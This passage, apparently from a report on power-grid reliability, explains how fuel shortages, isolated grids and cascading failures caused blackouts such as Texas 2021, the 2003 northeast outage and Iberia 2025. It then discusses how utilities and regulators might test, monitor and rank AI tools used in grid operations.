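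The load shedding also reduced the fuel supply. Local utilities had plans to keep power on for critical customers such as hospitals, but those plans left out most of the gas production and processing sites in the inquiry's survey. ERCOT decides how much load to shed and lets the utilities choose which circuits to cut, and it did not anticipate that the cuts would reach gas facilities. Gas production had already been falling for a week, so the power cuts worsened a shortage that the cold had started.

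A simple calculation shows how much this feedback can matter. Let S be the initial shortage, L the load that operators must shed, and k the generation lost through lack of gas for each megawatt they disconnect. The load shed has to cover both losses:

L = S + kL, so L = S / (1 − k)

For a shortage of 10,000 MW, operators would have to shed 12,500 MW if k is 0.2, and 20,000 MW if k is 0.5. If k reaches 1, no amount of load shedding restores the balance. These values of k are invented. The real effect would also be delayed, because gas already in the pipelines would keep plants running for a while.

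More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. Operators try to rotate outages so that nobody is without power for long, but they had to shed too much load to do this. At least a quarter of demand in Texas has to stay connected to relays that shed load automatically if the frequency drops. Utilities also had to exclude critical customers, so they ran short of circuits to rotate and had to use some of those set aside for the relays.

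Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW from other grids. FERC and NERC contrast this with MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid north of Texas. Their imports from the east peaked at nearly 13,000 MW and were available because the arctic weather had not reached the eastern states. At their worst points, MISO and SPP shed a combined 3,418 MW of load. The imports explain only part of why they shed less than Texas, because they had also lost less generation.

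### Ireland and Taiwan

Concerns about Europe's electricity supply this winter are often about places with few or weak connections to other grids. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, expects adequate supply across most of the continent but identifies risks in Cyprus, which has no connection to the continental network. It also identifies risks in Malta and Ireland, but emergency plants held outside the market greatly reduce them. Moldova relies heavily on one link with Romania, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană* (2026).

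On a small grid, one failure removes a large share of supply. Irish operators must be ready to lose a 500 MW source, which is nearly 7% of the island's peak demand. Losing the 1.2 GW plant in the invented grid would remove only about 2% of what customers use. Even so, Ireland's outlook for this winter is good. The Irish Times' *Britain supplying 16% of Irish electricity, EirGrid says* (2026) reports an expected margin of 1,000 MW on the Republic's day of highest demand. The loss-of-load expectation is less than 50 minutes for the five winter months, against a standard of three hours a year.

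EirGrid's *Winter Outlook 2025/26* (2025) put the loss-of-load expectation at 1.1 hours with about 1,400 MW of emergency plants and 43.4 hours without them. EirGrid used its temporary generators twice in summer 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Regulators cut estimates of future electricity demand despite signs of pressure* (2026), one occasion was the August eclipse, when solar output disappeared, little or no other renewable power was available, and demand exceeded expectations. An eclipse affects every solar farm in a region at once, though astronomers can predict it years ahead. EirGrid expects the system to miss its three-hour standard from 2026 to 2028.

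Ireland imports both electricity and gas from Britain. Three undersea cables provide about 16% of the island's electricity, and the gas arrives through the Moffat terminal in Scotland. A serious gas shortage in Britain could therefore reduce Ireland's power imports and the fuel for its power plants at the same time. The 1.1-hour figure does not include that possibility, because EirGrid's calculation for 2025–26 assumed that gas from Moffat and from Ireland's own Corrib field would continue without interruption.

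Such a shortage looks unlikely this winter. The National's *UK power supply forecasts warn of 'tight winter days' as costs soar* (2026) reports that Britain can supply 592 million cubic metres of gas a day against an expected peak of 493 million. If the largest single part of the gas network failed, the buffer would shrink from 99 million to 18 million, less than 4% of peak demand, but supply would still cover the expected peak.

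Taiwan has no electrical connection to another grid, so it relies on fuel stocks instead of imported power. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) provided 48% of its electricity in 2025. Simorre (2026), in *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, calculates that Qatar supplied about a third of the LNG, equivalent to 16% of Taiwan's generation. The US Energy Information Administration's *2026 Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026) puts the island's gas stock at 10 to 11 days of supply. Japan's main utilities held about 20 days of LNG at the start of March 2026, according to Argus Media.

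The war in Iran tested this arrangement by closing most of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for Qatar's gas. At constant consumption, an 11-day stock lasts about 32 days if only Qatar's third of deliveries stops, which leaves time to buy gas elsewhere. Taiwan did so and also increased coal generation, according to Ong's *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market* (2026). It held a 40-day reserve of coal, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) reported that the government said in May there had been no electricity shortages since the war began. Taiwan could manage the loss because it had a second fuel and several weeks' notice, whereas Texas lost gas production and power plants within days.

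### When neighbours need the same power

Imports help most when the neighbour is short of power at different times. Suppose that on 2% of winter evenings an island needs imports to avoid a shortage, and that on 2% of winter evenings its neighbour has nothing to spare. If the two conditions are unrelated, they coincide on 0.04% of evenings. If the neighbour has nothing to spare on half of the evenings when the island needs imports, they coincide on 1%, 25 times as often.

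Britain and Ireland are probably closer to the second case than the first. Britain's supply is tightest on cold days with little wind or sun, according to LBC's *Energy system stable for winter despite overseas gas reliance, analysis finds*. RTÉ reports that Ireland's gas network operator also links its highest demand to very cold, calm days. A single area of still air can cover both islands.

So far the imports have arrived when Ireland needed them. In the ten periods with the tightest margins in winter 2024–25, the Republic imported an average of 629 MW from Britain, EirGrid reports. But ten periods are a small sample, and Britain may have had power to spare in all of them. EirGrid (2026) lists the Republic's two cables to Britain as available for 99–100% of January 2026, but even reliable cables can supply the Republic only when Britain has power to export.

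Neighbouring countries can also compete for fuel. One of Taiwan's options in the Hormuz crisis was mutual assistance with Japan and South Korea, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Both also buy LNG on the world market, so the strait's closure could have left all three countries short of gas.

### What a forecasting or dispatch model has to include

A dispatch model that checks only each plant's maximum output can schedule power for which there is no fuel. If hᵢ is the gas that plant i burns per megawatt, pᵢ its output, H the gas that homes and businesses use, and G the most the pipeline can deliver, the dispatch also has to satisfy

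Σ hᵢpᵢ + H ≤ G

Suppose a pipeline carries enough gas to generate 3,000 MW and supplies four 500 MW plants. Heating normally uses the equivalent of 1,000 MW, so all four plants can run. On a very cold day, heating uses the equivalent of 1,800 MW, and the plants can produce only 1,200 MW in total, even though all four are in working order. A model that leaves out the pipeline's limit would count the missing 800 MW as available capacity or reserve. The feasibility repairs described earlier would also count it, because they don't check whether a plant has fuel.

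Assumed outage rates also have to vary with the weather. Suppose each of ten units is out 4.5% of the time on ordinary days and 30% of the time on the coldest 2% of days. The average is still about 5%, but on a cold day the chance that at least three are out is 62%, compared with 1.2% in the first example. Temperature alone isn't enough to predict these outages. In 2021, 81% of the freezing-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, and FERC and NERC recommended that owners also account for wind and precipitation. A program that relied on the owners' limits would have predicted that most of those units would keep running.

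For imports, the model needs the capacity of the cables and a forecast of the neighbour's spare capacity in the same weather. The AI model that EirGrid tested for sizing reserves partly does this. Moshari and colleagues trained it on British as well as Irish data, including the price difference between the two markets, which affects the direction of flow. Gas supply is not among the inputs they list, so an interruption would appear in the model's data only through its effects, such as plants that their owners report as unavailable. The forecast covers only the largest source, but reserve also has to cover other equipment that the same fault disconnects. The operators plan to add this as a fixed percentage.

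Adding gas supply as an input would not be enough if the supply never failed during the years covered by the training data. Writing the fuel limit into the dispatch as an explicit constraint is safer, because the limit then applies even on days unlike any in the training data. Engineers could also test a model by replaying February 2021 with and without the link between gas and power. If both runs showed the same spare capacity, the model would be missing how that link led to the blackouts.

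### Backup and its own dependencies

Batteries can replace lost supply within a second, and Europe's battery capacity has more than doubled in a year to 38 GW, according to ENTSO-E. But in Texas, 20 GW of batteries that could run for four hours would have covered only the first few hours of an emergency that lasted nearly three days, with little spare power to recharge them. Stored fuel lasts longer, if it is close to the plant and equipment can still deliver it in the cold.

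Dual-fuel plants can burn oil when gas runs out. If gas is unavailable 1% of the time and oil 2% of the time, and the shortages are independent, the plant lacks both 0.02% of the time. But if icy roads block oil deliveries in half of the storms that interrupt the gas, it lacks both at least 0.5% of the time. A large tank on site avoids most of this problem, though the owner must pay for fuel that the plant may never burn. Operators also need to test the switch between fuels in cold weather, because the valves and pumps for the second fuel can freeze too.

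Reducing demand needs no fuel, but it needs notice and working communications. Ireland's emergency arrangements with large electricity users require at least an hour's warning, so they can help with an evening shortage but not with the sudden loss of a cable. A data centre that responds by starting its own gas generators still depends on the gas network. Some customers, such as the Texas gas facilities, should stay connected even if they would accept payment to disconnect.

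New interconnectors give a grid access to different weather and fuels. The planned cable to France will make Ireland less dependent on Britain, but it will also increase the largest loss of supply that operators must cover. Heavy imports can strain the network too. During the 2021 storm, while large amounts of power were flowing west, MISO identified a 345-kilovolt line whose loss would endanger the grid. The line failed minutes later. MISO relieved the danger by cutting the power passing through its network to SPP, but SPP then had to disconnect as much as 2,718 MW of its customers' demand.

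## How a local failure becomes a widespread blackout

When that line failed in 2021, operators disconnected some customers and the rest of the grid kept running. In August 2003, the loss of a few lines of the same voltage in Ohio led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The outcomes differed because operators in 2021 could still control what happened next.

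In a shortage, the operator knows roughly how much power is missing and can restore the balance by disconnecting that much demand. Relays can also do this automatically. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that a sudden fall in frequency in Britain in August 2019 left more than a million customers without power for nearly an hour, but the grid as a whole survived. In a cascading failure, each failure changes the flows, frequency or voltage elsewhere and can cause the next, so how much load to shed, and where, may change within seconds. A shortage can also become a cascade if operators shed load too slowly, and Texas came within minutes of this in 2021.

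### How failures spread

The simplest way for a failure to spread is by overloading other lines. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 MW, bring 900 MW to a city, so each carries 300 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, both trip (disconnect automatically), and the city loses all 900 MW. If the lines had been bringing in only 700 MW, the remaining two would carry 350 MW each and stay connected. The three lines can withstand the loss of one only if they carry a total of 800 MW or less.

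At 900 MW, nothing looks wrong before a failure because each line is at 75% of its limit. To see the danger, the operator needs contingency analysis, a program that simulates possible failures. After the first failure, the operator may have a few minutes to act, because an overloaded wire takes time to heat up, expand and sag towards the ground. Disconnecting 100 MW of demand in the city within those minutes would keep the other 800 MW supplied.

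A forecast error can create this situation without causing a shortage. If the operator expected the city to need 700 MW from outside and it actually needs 900 MW, distant plants may easily cover the extra 200 MW from their reserve. The frequency stays normal, but the lines can no longer withstand a single failure.

Falling frequency affects every generator on the grid at once. Suppose a region imports 3 of the 10 GW it uses and has 30 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy in its own machines. If all its lines to neighbouring grids trip, the frequency starts to fall from 50 hertz at 50 × 3 / (2 × 30) = 2.5 hertz per second. If nothing corrects the shortage, it reaches 47.5 hertz after one second. Many plants disconnect at around that level to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

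Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to build up electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy on balance. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar). Too much in an area raises the voltage and too little lowers it. It travels poorly over long distances, so equipment nearby has to supply or absorb it. A power line does both at once:

net supply = B × V² − 3 × X × I²

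where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are constants that depend on how the line is built. A 400-kilovolt line 200 kilometres long might supply 130 Mvar whatever it carries. It would absorb about 180 Mvar while carrying 700 MW, but only 45 Mvar while carrying 350 MW. Halving the flow turns the line from a net absorber of 50 Mvar into a net supplier of 85 Mvar, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded.

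Grid voltage can fall or rise uncontrollably. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes how an uncontrolled fall, which contributed to a French blackout in 1978, develops. When voltage on the main grid drops, transformers automatically adjust to restore the voltage that customers receive. This draws more power from the main grid and lowers its voltage further. An uncontrolled rise in voltage caused the Iberian blackout.

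Protective relays can help a local failure spread. A relay disconnects a line or generator to prevent damage, but the rest of the grid must then do without it. Some relays also respond to low voltage and heavy current as if there were a fault. These relays can use the ratio of voltage to current, which drops sharply during a short circuit, to estimate how far away the short circuit is. If the voltage falls to 90% of normal and the current doubles because other lines have failed, the ratio falls to 45% of its earlier value. The relay may then disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it.

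### Models of cascades

A branching model describes how easily failures spread without describing the grid itself. Let λ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure then causes λ more on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

The spread around this average also matters. The table assumes the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events.

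| λ | Expected total failures | Standard deviation | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |

Even at λ = 0.9, the first failure often causes no others. The average total is ten because a few cascades are very large. A year without a major blackout is therefore weak evidence that a grid is far from the danger level. If λ reaches 1, the expected total is infinite in the model, although a real cascade stops when no components are left to fail.

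Suppose each failure shifts load onto ten other components. At the forecast level of demand, 5% of them lack the spare capacity to carry it, so each failure causes an average of 0.5 more (λ = 0.5). If demand is higher than forecast and the share rises to 9%, λ is 0.9 and the expected total, including the first failure, increases from two to ten. In a real cascade, λ would change as failures use up spare capacity and load shedding restores some of it. The model also doesn't predict which line will fail.

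Power-flow models calculate how electricity divides among the available lines. A typical simulation removes one component, recalculates every flow, disconnects whatever is now over its limit, and repeats until nothing else fails. The result can differ from that of the three-line example, where identical lines could safely carry 700 MW after one failed. If the third line has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the other two, it carries half as much power as each of them. At 700 MW, the flows are 280, 280 and 140 MW. If one of the first two lines fails, the other carries two thirds of the total, or 467 MW, and trips. The third line then has to carry all 700 MW and trips as well.

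Simpler DC power-flow models ignore voltage and reactive power, so they could not reproduce the Iberian collapse. Full AC models include both, and dynamic models also track frequency and relay actions over fractions of a second. But dynamic models need the settings of thousands of devices, and those settings may be missing or wrong.

Purely topological models map only the connections in a network and leave out electricity. Some link a power network to a communications network, with each substation depending on one communications node and each node depending on one substation. The model counts a component as failed when it loses the component it depends on or is cut off from the largest remaining part of its own network. In these models, removing a few nodes can make both networks collapse suddenly.

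The rules in topological models can exaggerate the danger. Substations and control centres have backup batteries, and a generator can keep running without a data link, as the wind and solar farms in Poland did during the 2025 cyberattack. A region cut off from the main grid can stay powered if it has enough generation of its own. The rules can also miss real dangers. Power doesn't follow the shortest path, so losing one line can overload another that isn't next to it, and a voltage collapse can begin while nearly every line is still connected. Topological models are useful for finding dependencies worth studying, but predicting how far a blackout would spread requires modelling the physics of the grid.

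### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, problems on the grid built up for almost two hours, then spread across the region in minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that 61,800 MW of demand was lost in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

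At 14:14, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the blackout began. The operators did not know this, so they took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was operating normally. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated limit. Neighbouring operators telephoned about what they were seeing, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms to confirm it.

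MISO, which coordinated reliability in the area, had also been without reliable state estimation since 12:15. Its state estimator wrongly treated a line as in service, so the results did not match the readings. An analyst corrected this but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, and the status of a second line later caused the same problem. Without a sound estimate, MISO could not use contingency analysis to identify that the next failure would be dangerous. The state estimator was not fully back in service until about 16:04.

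By then smaller lines were failing as they took over the flow from the three large ones. At 16:05:57, another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, tripped because high current and low voltage triggered its relay, although there was no fault. Less than five minutes later, parts of the northeastern grid had broken into separate islands. Investigators estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the load eventually lost.

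NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of people and organisations, not to the alarm failure itself. The programs that failed were conventional software, but the distinction also matters for AI, because a company that relies on a program must have a way to notice when it stops working.

A wrong AI output could contribute to a blackout in the same way as the failed alarm or the failed state estimate. A program that filters alarms might hide a line trip among hundreds of less important messages. A learned state estimator might fill in missing readings with values from an ordinary afternoon and show power flowing on a line that was out of service. This error would be harder to notice than the one at MISO, where the conventional program produced visibly poor results, because a neural network would return a complete and plausible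 picture.

A low demand forecast could have contributed earlier by leaving too little generation running near Cleveland. The Task Force reported that forecasts were below actual demand from 11 to 14 August, but it found that the grid could still withstand any single failure just before the first of the three lines tripped. The low forecasts alone therefore do not explain the blackout.

Several protections would still work after an AI error of this kind. Line relays would clear short circuits, neighbouring operators would have their own measurements, and underfrequency relays would disconnect customers. But the relays on overloaded lines would help spread the cascade, and nobody would know to order the 1,500 MW of load shedding in time. An independent signal that the alarm system is working and a direct comparison of line status with a neighbour's data would do more to prevent a repeat.

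### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. A European panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel found that many interacting factors caused the blackout, especially gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. The panel's published list of causes does not include an AI program.

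Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* begins its account with two episodes of oscillation, when power swung back and forth across the grid, in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. This calmed the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

Many Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. If a farm absorbs 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it produces, a fall in output from 500 to 300 MW cuts its absorption from 100 to 60 Mvar. This raises the voltage at a time when the farm may need to hold it down. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Smaller plants also reduced output or disconnected, and some rooftop panels tripped on high voltage, so local networks drew more power from the main grid.

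At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces over the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused further trips. ENTSO-E's slide presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 and that their AC connections to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21.

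The voltage had little room to rise safely. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some plants tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and several conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than expected. Operators also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but switched them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

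WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that missing fault records prevented it from explaining some of the generator trips, and that inaccurate clocks made it hard to establish the exact order of events. The panel's account of voltage control rests on much more than the unexplained trips, but any simulation presented as reproducing every step should be treated with caution.

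Extra generating reserve alone would not necessarily have prevented the blackout. This is a fairly strong inference from the panel's findings. Spain was exporting about 5 GW when the trouble began, so it had no shortage of generation, and an idle plant held in reserve would have absorbed no reactive power. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have stopped the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of the European grid. If a gas plant in southern Spain had already been running and controlling voltage, it might well have helped by absorbing reactive power.

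UKERC, a British energy research centre, also rejects the explanation that the blackout happened simply because Spain had too much renewable energy. Wind and solar farms can control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to, and the grid operator was waiting for approval to change the rules.

There is more disagreement about whether the day's choice of power plants contributed. EPRI, a research institute, notes in a review funded by two Spanish generating companies that the number of scheduled plants able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), responds that the final report does not list its schedule among the causes, and that every analysis showed the system meeting the required security criteria. Both claims can be true if the criteria did not test for a voltage rise this fast. In that case, a scheduling program trained to satisfy those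 criteria would have missed the same risk.

The voltage in Spain stayed above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, but the official scale for grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, according to a copy of the relevant section posted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). An AI warning system trained on labels from that scale would not learn to treat the rise as a violation.

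The table traces where a wrong AI output could have entered the sequence.

| Stage | Possible AI error | Protection that would still act |
|---|---|---|
| Day before | A scheduling program picks the cheapest plants and leaves too few in the south that can control voltage | Security studies and the operator's power to start more plants, if the studies include fast voltage changes |
| Half an hour before | An assistant recommends disconnecting reactors during a brief dip, or reconnecting lines without predicting the rise in voltage | The operator's review of each action, and contingency analysis if it has time to run |
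| Final 90 seconds | A program cuts solar output quickly in response to prices, which also cuts the absorption of reactive power | Automatic voltage control where it exists, generator relays, load shedding and separation from France |

Human review would have offered little protection in the last two stages. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, while the software that checks their effects typically runs every five or ten minutes. Operators could therefore make several changes before the software had assessed the first. In the final 90 seconds, they had no time to compare options.

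Automatic equipment can act in time. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, controllers switched 35 reactive-power devices in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse, EPRI reports. The Iberian panel recommends automatic reactors and voltage control by renewable plants, and both would protect against bad AI recommendations as well as human mistakes. A separate European investigation found that overvoltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

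### Load shedding and islanding

Underfrequency relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages as the frequency falls. If a region suddenly lost 3 GW of imports, its relays would need to disconnect about 3 GW of demand within a second. The relays don't depend on a forecast or on an operator's understanding of the grid, so they can still work when an AI program has gotten the forecast wrong and misled the operator.

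Load shedding corrects a shortage of power, but high voltage was driving the cascade in Spain and Portugal, so the relays worked as designed and could not stop it. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further, and EPRI warns that load shedding can speed up a collapse on a grid with poor voltage control. Within two months of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledged that its defence systems could not isolate an incident of this kind.

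Rooftop solar weakens load shedding even in an ordinary shortage. Suppose the customers on one circuit use 10 MW. Disconnecting it on a winter evening relieves the grid of 10 MW, but if panels supply 8 MW at noon, the relief is only 2 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, the circuit is exporting 2 MW and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. The Iberian panel recommends relays that leave exporting circuits connected. An AI estimate of rooftop output could help operators see how much load the relays would remove, but if the estimate was too low, operators would expect more relief than they would get.

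Islanding separates a failing area from a healthy one, or splits a grid into parts that can each keep running. In January 2021, the continental European grid split in two for an hour without major effects on consumers, according to ENTSO-E (2021). In 2025, protective devices disconnected Spain from France and kept the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. But the split did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal, where generators were already disconnecting.

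An island survives only if its generation and demand are close enough to balance before the frequency moves too far. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II* (2023) tests this for many possible splits of the continental grid in scenarios for 2030 and 2040. It calculates how fast the frequency would initially change in each part for every hour of the year. It also simulates whether the frequency would leave the range of 47.5 to 51.5 hertz, since a split can end in a blackout even if the initial change is slower than 1 hertz per second. The region in the earlier example would be at serious risk of a blackout because its frequency would fall by 2.5 hertz per second.

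When a grid splits into islands, which ones can survive depends on how much power is flowing between them at that moment. A dispatch program that saves money by importing more power can leave an area less able to run on its own, even though every line is within its limit. Operators can prevent this by capping imports or requiring a minimum amount of local rotational energy, but this means running some plants that are more expensive.

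### Simulating the path from a wrong forecast to a cascade

Simulations of altered forecasts have produced line overloads that could start a cascade. In the University of Washington study of false temperature data, this happened on one simulated day, assuming the operator could not revise the schedule. To estimate the risk of a cascade, a simulation would also have to include the relays on the overloaded lines, how power flows change after each line trips, and what operators do in the meantime.

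In the three-line example, suppose the forecast flow into the city is 700 MW and the forecast error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. The flow then exceeds the safe level of 800 MW in 15.9% of hours. If one of the lines fails in one hour out of 1,000, regardless of the flow, a failure coincides with an unsafe flow about once in 6,300 hours. If the model's forecasts are 50 MW too low on average, this happens about once in 3,200 hours.

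Line failures may depend on the flow, because hot weather both raises demand and makes wires sag. If a line is ten times as likely to fail when the flow is above 800 MW, the three lines fail together about once in 630 hours with the unbiased forecast and once in 320 with the biased one. This dependence matters more than the forecast bias, and a simulation that ignores it could understate the danger by a factor of ten.

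These rates also assume that nobody corrects the flow before a line fails. If contingency analysis runs every few minutes and operators promptly reduce the flow in 90% of the dangerous hours, the risk falls by about 90%. This protects against a wrong forecast, because the analysis uses current measurements, but not if the state estimate is wrong as well. If the estimated flow were 700 MW and the real flow were 900 MW, the analysis would indicate that the city could safely lose a line.

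## Who checks AI used in grid operations

Before an AI tool goes into service, someone, usually the company that wants to use it, has to check how it could fail together with the programs around it. In the Idaho National Laboratory white paper *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity industry and expected companies to adopt AI faster than regulators could write rules for it.

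### From proposal to retirement

Suppose the operator of the invented grid wants to replace its day-ahead net-load forecast with a machine-learning model. A careful operator would follow something like the sequence below, though no law requires all of it.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | The team proposing the tool and the company's risk staff | Which decisions depend on the forecast, and what happens if it is 5 GW too low |
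| Offline testing | Engineers who did not build the model | Errors in the tightest hours, including storms left out of the training data |
| Trial beside the existing system | Control-room managers | Both forecasts for the same days, and what staff would have done differently |
| Approval | The executive responsible for reliability | Test results, limits on the tool's use, and a fallback that works |
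| Monitoring | A named owner in the forecasting team | Average error, missed extremes and changes in the inputs |
| Incident reporting | Control-room and compliance staff | Logs of the inputs, the forecast and what operators did |
| Withdrawal | The shift manager in an emergency, the executive permanently | A breach of limits that the company set beforehand |

During the trial, the new model makes forecasts but nobody acts on them. This is safe, but it reveals little about rare errors. If a serious error has probability p each evening and the evenings are independent, the chance of seeing none in n evenings is

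(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model runs for n evenings without a serious error, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n. After 90 evenings without an error, the true rate could still be 3.3%, or 12 evenings a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.135%, the chance of a shortage in the earlier example with 3,000 MW of reserve, would take about 2,200 error-free evenings, or six years, and the grid would have changed by then. Approval therefore has to depend partly on limits to the damage, such as a minimum reserve that the model can't reduce.

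Monitoring is better at catching persistent errors. If daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, their average over 16 evenings has a standard deviation of 250 MW. If a model's forecasts were 500 MW too low on average over those evenings, its owner would have good reason to investigate. Staff also need to review large errors individually, because an average can hide them.

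The operator can withdraw the model quickly only if the old forecast still runs and staff know how to use it. Stewart and colleagues point out that a supplier may also go out of business while the utility still needs its product. Small utilities are more exposed to this risk because they tend to buy finished products and often can't persuade suppliers to change them. Larger ones can test several tools on their own equipment first.

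### Ranking tools by risk

A regulator with hundreds of tools to oversee has to decide which to examine first. Heymann, Huang and colleagues, in *AI systems in the energy sector* (2026), propose ranking them by seven yes-or-no questions:

- Does the tool use data from people's observations or behaviour?
- Does it use live data for operational decisions?
- Does it use privacy-sensitive data?
- Is the model a black box, meaning that experts can't readily interpret it?
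- Does it update itself without a person checking the change?
- Does it form part of an automated process?
- Could a failure cause harm beyond one individual or locality?

They combine the answers with PROMETHEE II, a method for ranking options by comparing them in pairs. For tools a and b, let π(a, b) be the total weight of the questions to which a has the answer No and b has Yes. The score of a among n tools, called its net flow, is

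φ(a) = Σ [π(a, b) − π(b, a)] / (n − 1)

where the sum covers every other tool b. A higher score means less risk. Heymann and colleagues tried this on six applications in electricity transmission, some in use and others experimental. The table gives the results with equal weights.

| Application | Yes answers | Net flow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns in simulated shortages | 1 | +0.457 |
| Forecasting demand for planning studies | 2 | +0.286 |
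| Handling requests to connect renewable plants | 3 | +0.114 |
| Checking whether the grid would survive a disturbance | 5 | −0.229 |
| Estimating energy savings from smart-meter data | 5 | −0.229 |
| Controlling the grid's layout automatically | 6 | −0.400 |

The paper gives the demand forecasting tool a score of −0.286 and ranks it third, behind the tool for connection requests. But the forecasting tool's scores on the seven questions average +0.286, so the minus sign looks like a mistake, and the tool should rank second.

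With six tools and only two possible answers, a tool with a No scores higher on a question than a tool with a Yes, by 1.2 times the question's weight. A tool's net flow is therefore a constant minus 1.2 times the total weight of its Yes answers, and with equal weights the ranking depends only on how many Yes answers each tool has. In this version, a good result on one question can fully make up for a bad one on another question of equal weight, which Heymann and colleagues chose PROMETHEE partly to prevent.

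To test the ranking, the team asked six experts from energy companies and energy policy to sort cards listing the questions by importance. The experts placed blank cards between questions to show a wider gap, and stated how many times more important the top question was than the bottom one. Five of the six gave the greatest weight to widespread harm. The team then ran the ranking many times with random weights between the lowest and highest values for each question. The shortage-analysis tool came first in almost every run, and automatic control came last in all of them. The demand forecast and the connection tool often swapped places, and the two tools with five Yes answers did so less often.

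Much of that stability follows from the answers themselves. Automatic control has every Yes answer that four of the other tools have, so no set of positive weights could rank it as safer than any of them. The middle of the ranking is less reassuring, because with the weights from one expert, who cared strongly about privacy, the connection tool scores as slightly riskier than the live security check (a weighted Yes total of 0.55 against 0.54). A single score that combines privacy breaches and blackouts can mislead a regulator whose main concern is blackouts. Heymann and colleagues acknowledge that these harms differ greatly in severity and suggest graded answers as a next step.

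### Tools that affect one another

Ranking tools one at a time can't show how they interact. In the earlier example, the seven answers for each battery-trading program would be the same whether two programs were running or ten, but only the group of ten made the shortage grow.

Two tools can weaken each other's safeguards. Suppose a demand forecast and a reserve-setting model both rely on the same temperature forecast, which is far too warm. Net load that evening is 4 GW above the forecast, and the reserve model, which calculated a low risk of shortage, has cut the reserve from 3 GW to 2 GW. The shortage is 2 GW instead of 1 GW. A reviewer who examined either model separately might have had no reason to reject it.

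Testing every combination of AI systems isn't realistic. Heymann and colleagues estimate that Switzerland's more than 600 electricity companies could have 3,000 to 6,000 AI systems in total, and even 3,000 systems form about 4.5 million pairs. A regulator could narrow the search by asking each company for every tool's supplier, its main data sources and the programs that use its output. It could then test together the tools that share a supplier or a weather forecast, or that feed the same dispatch.

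Stewart and colleagues instead base safeguards on the consequences of failure. For actions that could do great harm, such as automatic protection of equipment, they suggest combining AI with a fallback and manual operation. For a customer's energy report, they accept more automation. This approach seems better because it leads reviewers to ask what limits the damage once a tool fails. A planning forecast with two Yes answers needs little protection if engineers use it for a study, but the same model needs much more if its output goes straight into unit commitment. The approach would still miss interactions if a reviewer traced the consequences of only one failure at a time.

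### The EU AI Act

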